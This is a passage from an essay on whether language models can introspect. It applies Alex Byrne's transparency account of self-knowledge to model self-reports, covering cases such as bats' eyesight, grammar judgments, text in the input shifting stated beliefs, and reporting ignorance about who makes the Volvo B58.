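The condition may be stricter than users need. A threshold program that accurately flagged every false belief would be very useful even if it didn't count as introspection.

### Answering by thinking about cows

Some philosophers doubt that people inspect their beliefs at all. Singh and colleagues attribute to Alex Byrne's *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018) the view that people answer the question "do I believe p?" by considering whether p is true. To find out whether they believe that cows produce milk, they think about cows. If they conclude that cows produce milk, they can add "I believe that" without examining anything further.

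Knowledge introspection resembles the first half of this procedure. A model considers the cow question and writes "Cows produce milk." On Byrne's view, that sentence may express the model's knowledge even though it mentions only cows, and the model doesn't need to look inward to turn it into "I hold that cows produce milk."

This meets Singh and colleagues' second condition, as they accept. They criticize the claim that models have a special capacity to inspect their own hidden states. They think views that treat self-knowledge as indirect are easier to satisfy.

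The procedure could give a model an advantage over outsiders. If a model believes that bats are blind, it can consider whether they are and answer "yes, I believe that", which is correct as a self-report. An outsider that knows bats can see will get this wrong if it considers bats instead of the model's other answers. As with self-simulation, the advantage appears only where the model and the outsider disagree about the fact. The commonsense test above would detect the advantage, but wouldn't show whether the model had inspected a belief or only thought about bats.

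All this assumes that the conclusion a model reaches when asked comes from the same state that guides its other answers. The grammar experiment gives reason to doubt that. Its prompts asked which sentence was better English, so the models were already following Byrne's procedure by considering the sentences instead of themselves. Yet their conclusions matched their own probabilities only weakly, and no better than they matched the probabilities of a similar model.

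A prompted answer can't always settle what a model believes, because then no self-report could be wrong. The model that picks the ostrich egg in one wording and the hen's egg in four others would believe whichever it had just named. A defender of the view could reasonably say that, for grammar, the prompted answer is the model's belief and a sentence's probability isn't. But a self-report is informative about the model beyond that one reply only if it agrees with knowledge the model has demonstrated elsewhere.

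The text in a model's input can also change what it concludes. After reading that George Auriol worked in London, a model may consider the question, conclude "London" and sincerely report this as its belief. Gemma's shift towards supplied beliefs suggests that the report could be accurate while the sentence stays in the input, but it would still be wrong about what the model will say in a new conversation without that sentence.

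Reporting ignorance is even harder. To say "I don't know who makes the Volvo B58", a model has to notice that thinking about the question doesn't produce an answer. Gemma-2-9B's most likely answer was "BMW", so the procedure would have led it to report believing that BMW makes the B58. The model also needs a sense of how far to trust its answer, which it can't get by thinking harder about buses.

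A model also cannot learn whether a belief influenced its answer by considering whether the belief is true. "I answered G because cows produce milk" is a claim about what caused the answer, and the model could confirm that cows produce milk without finding out whether that belief affected its choice.
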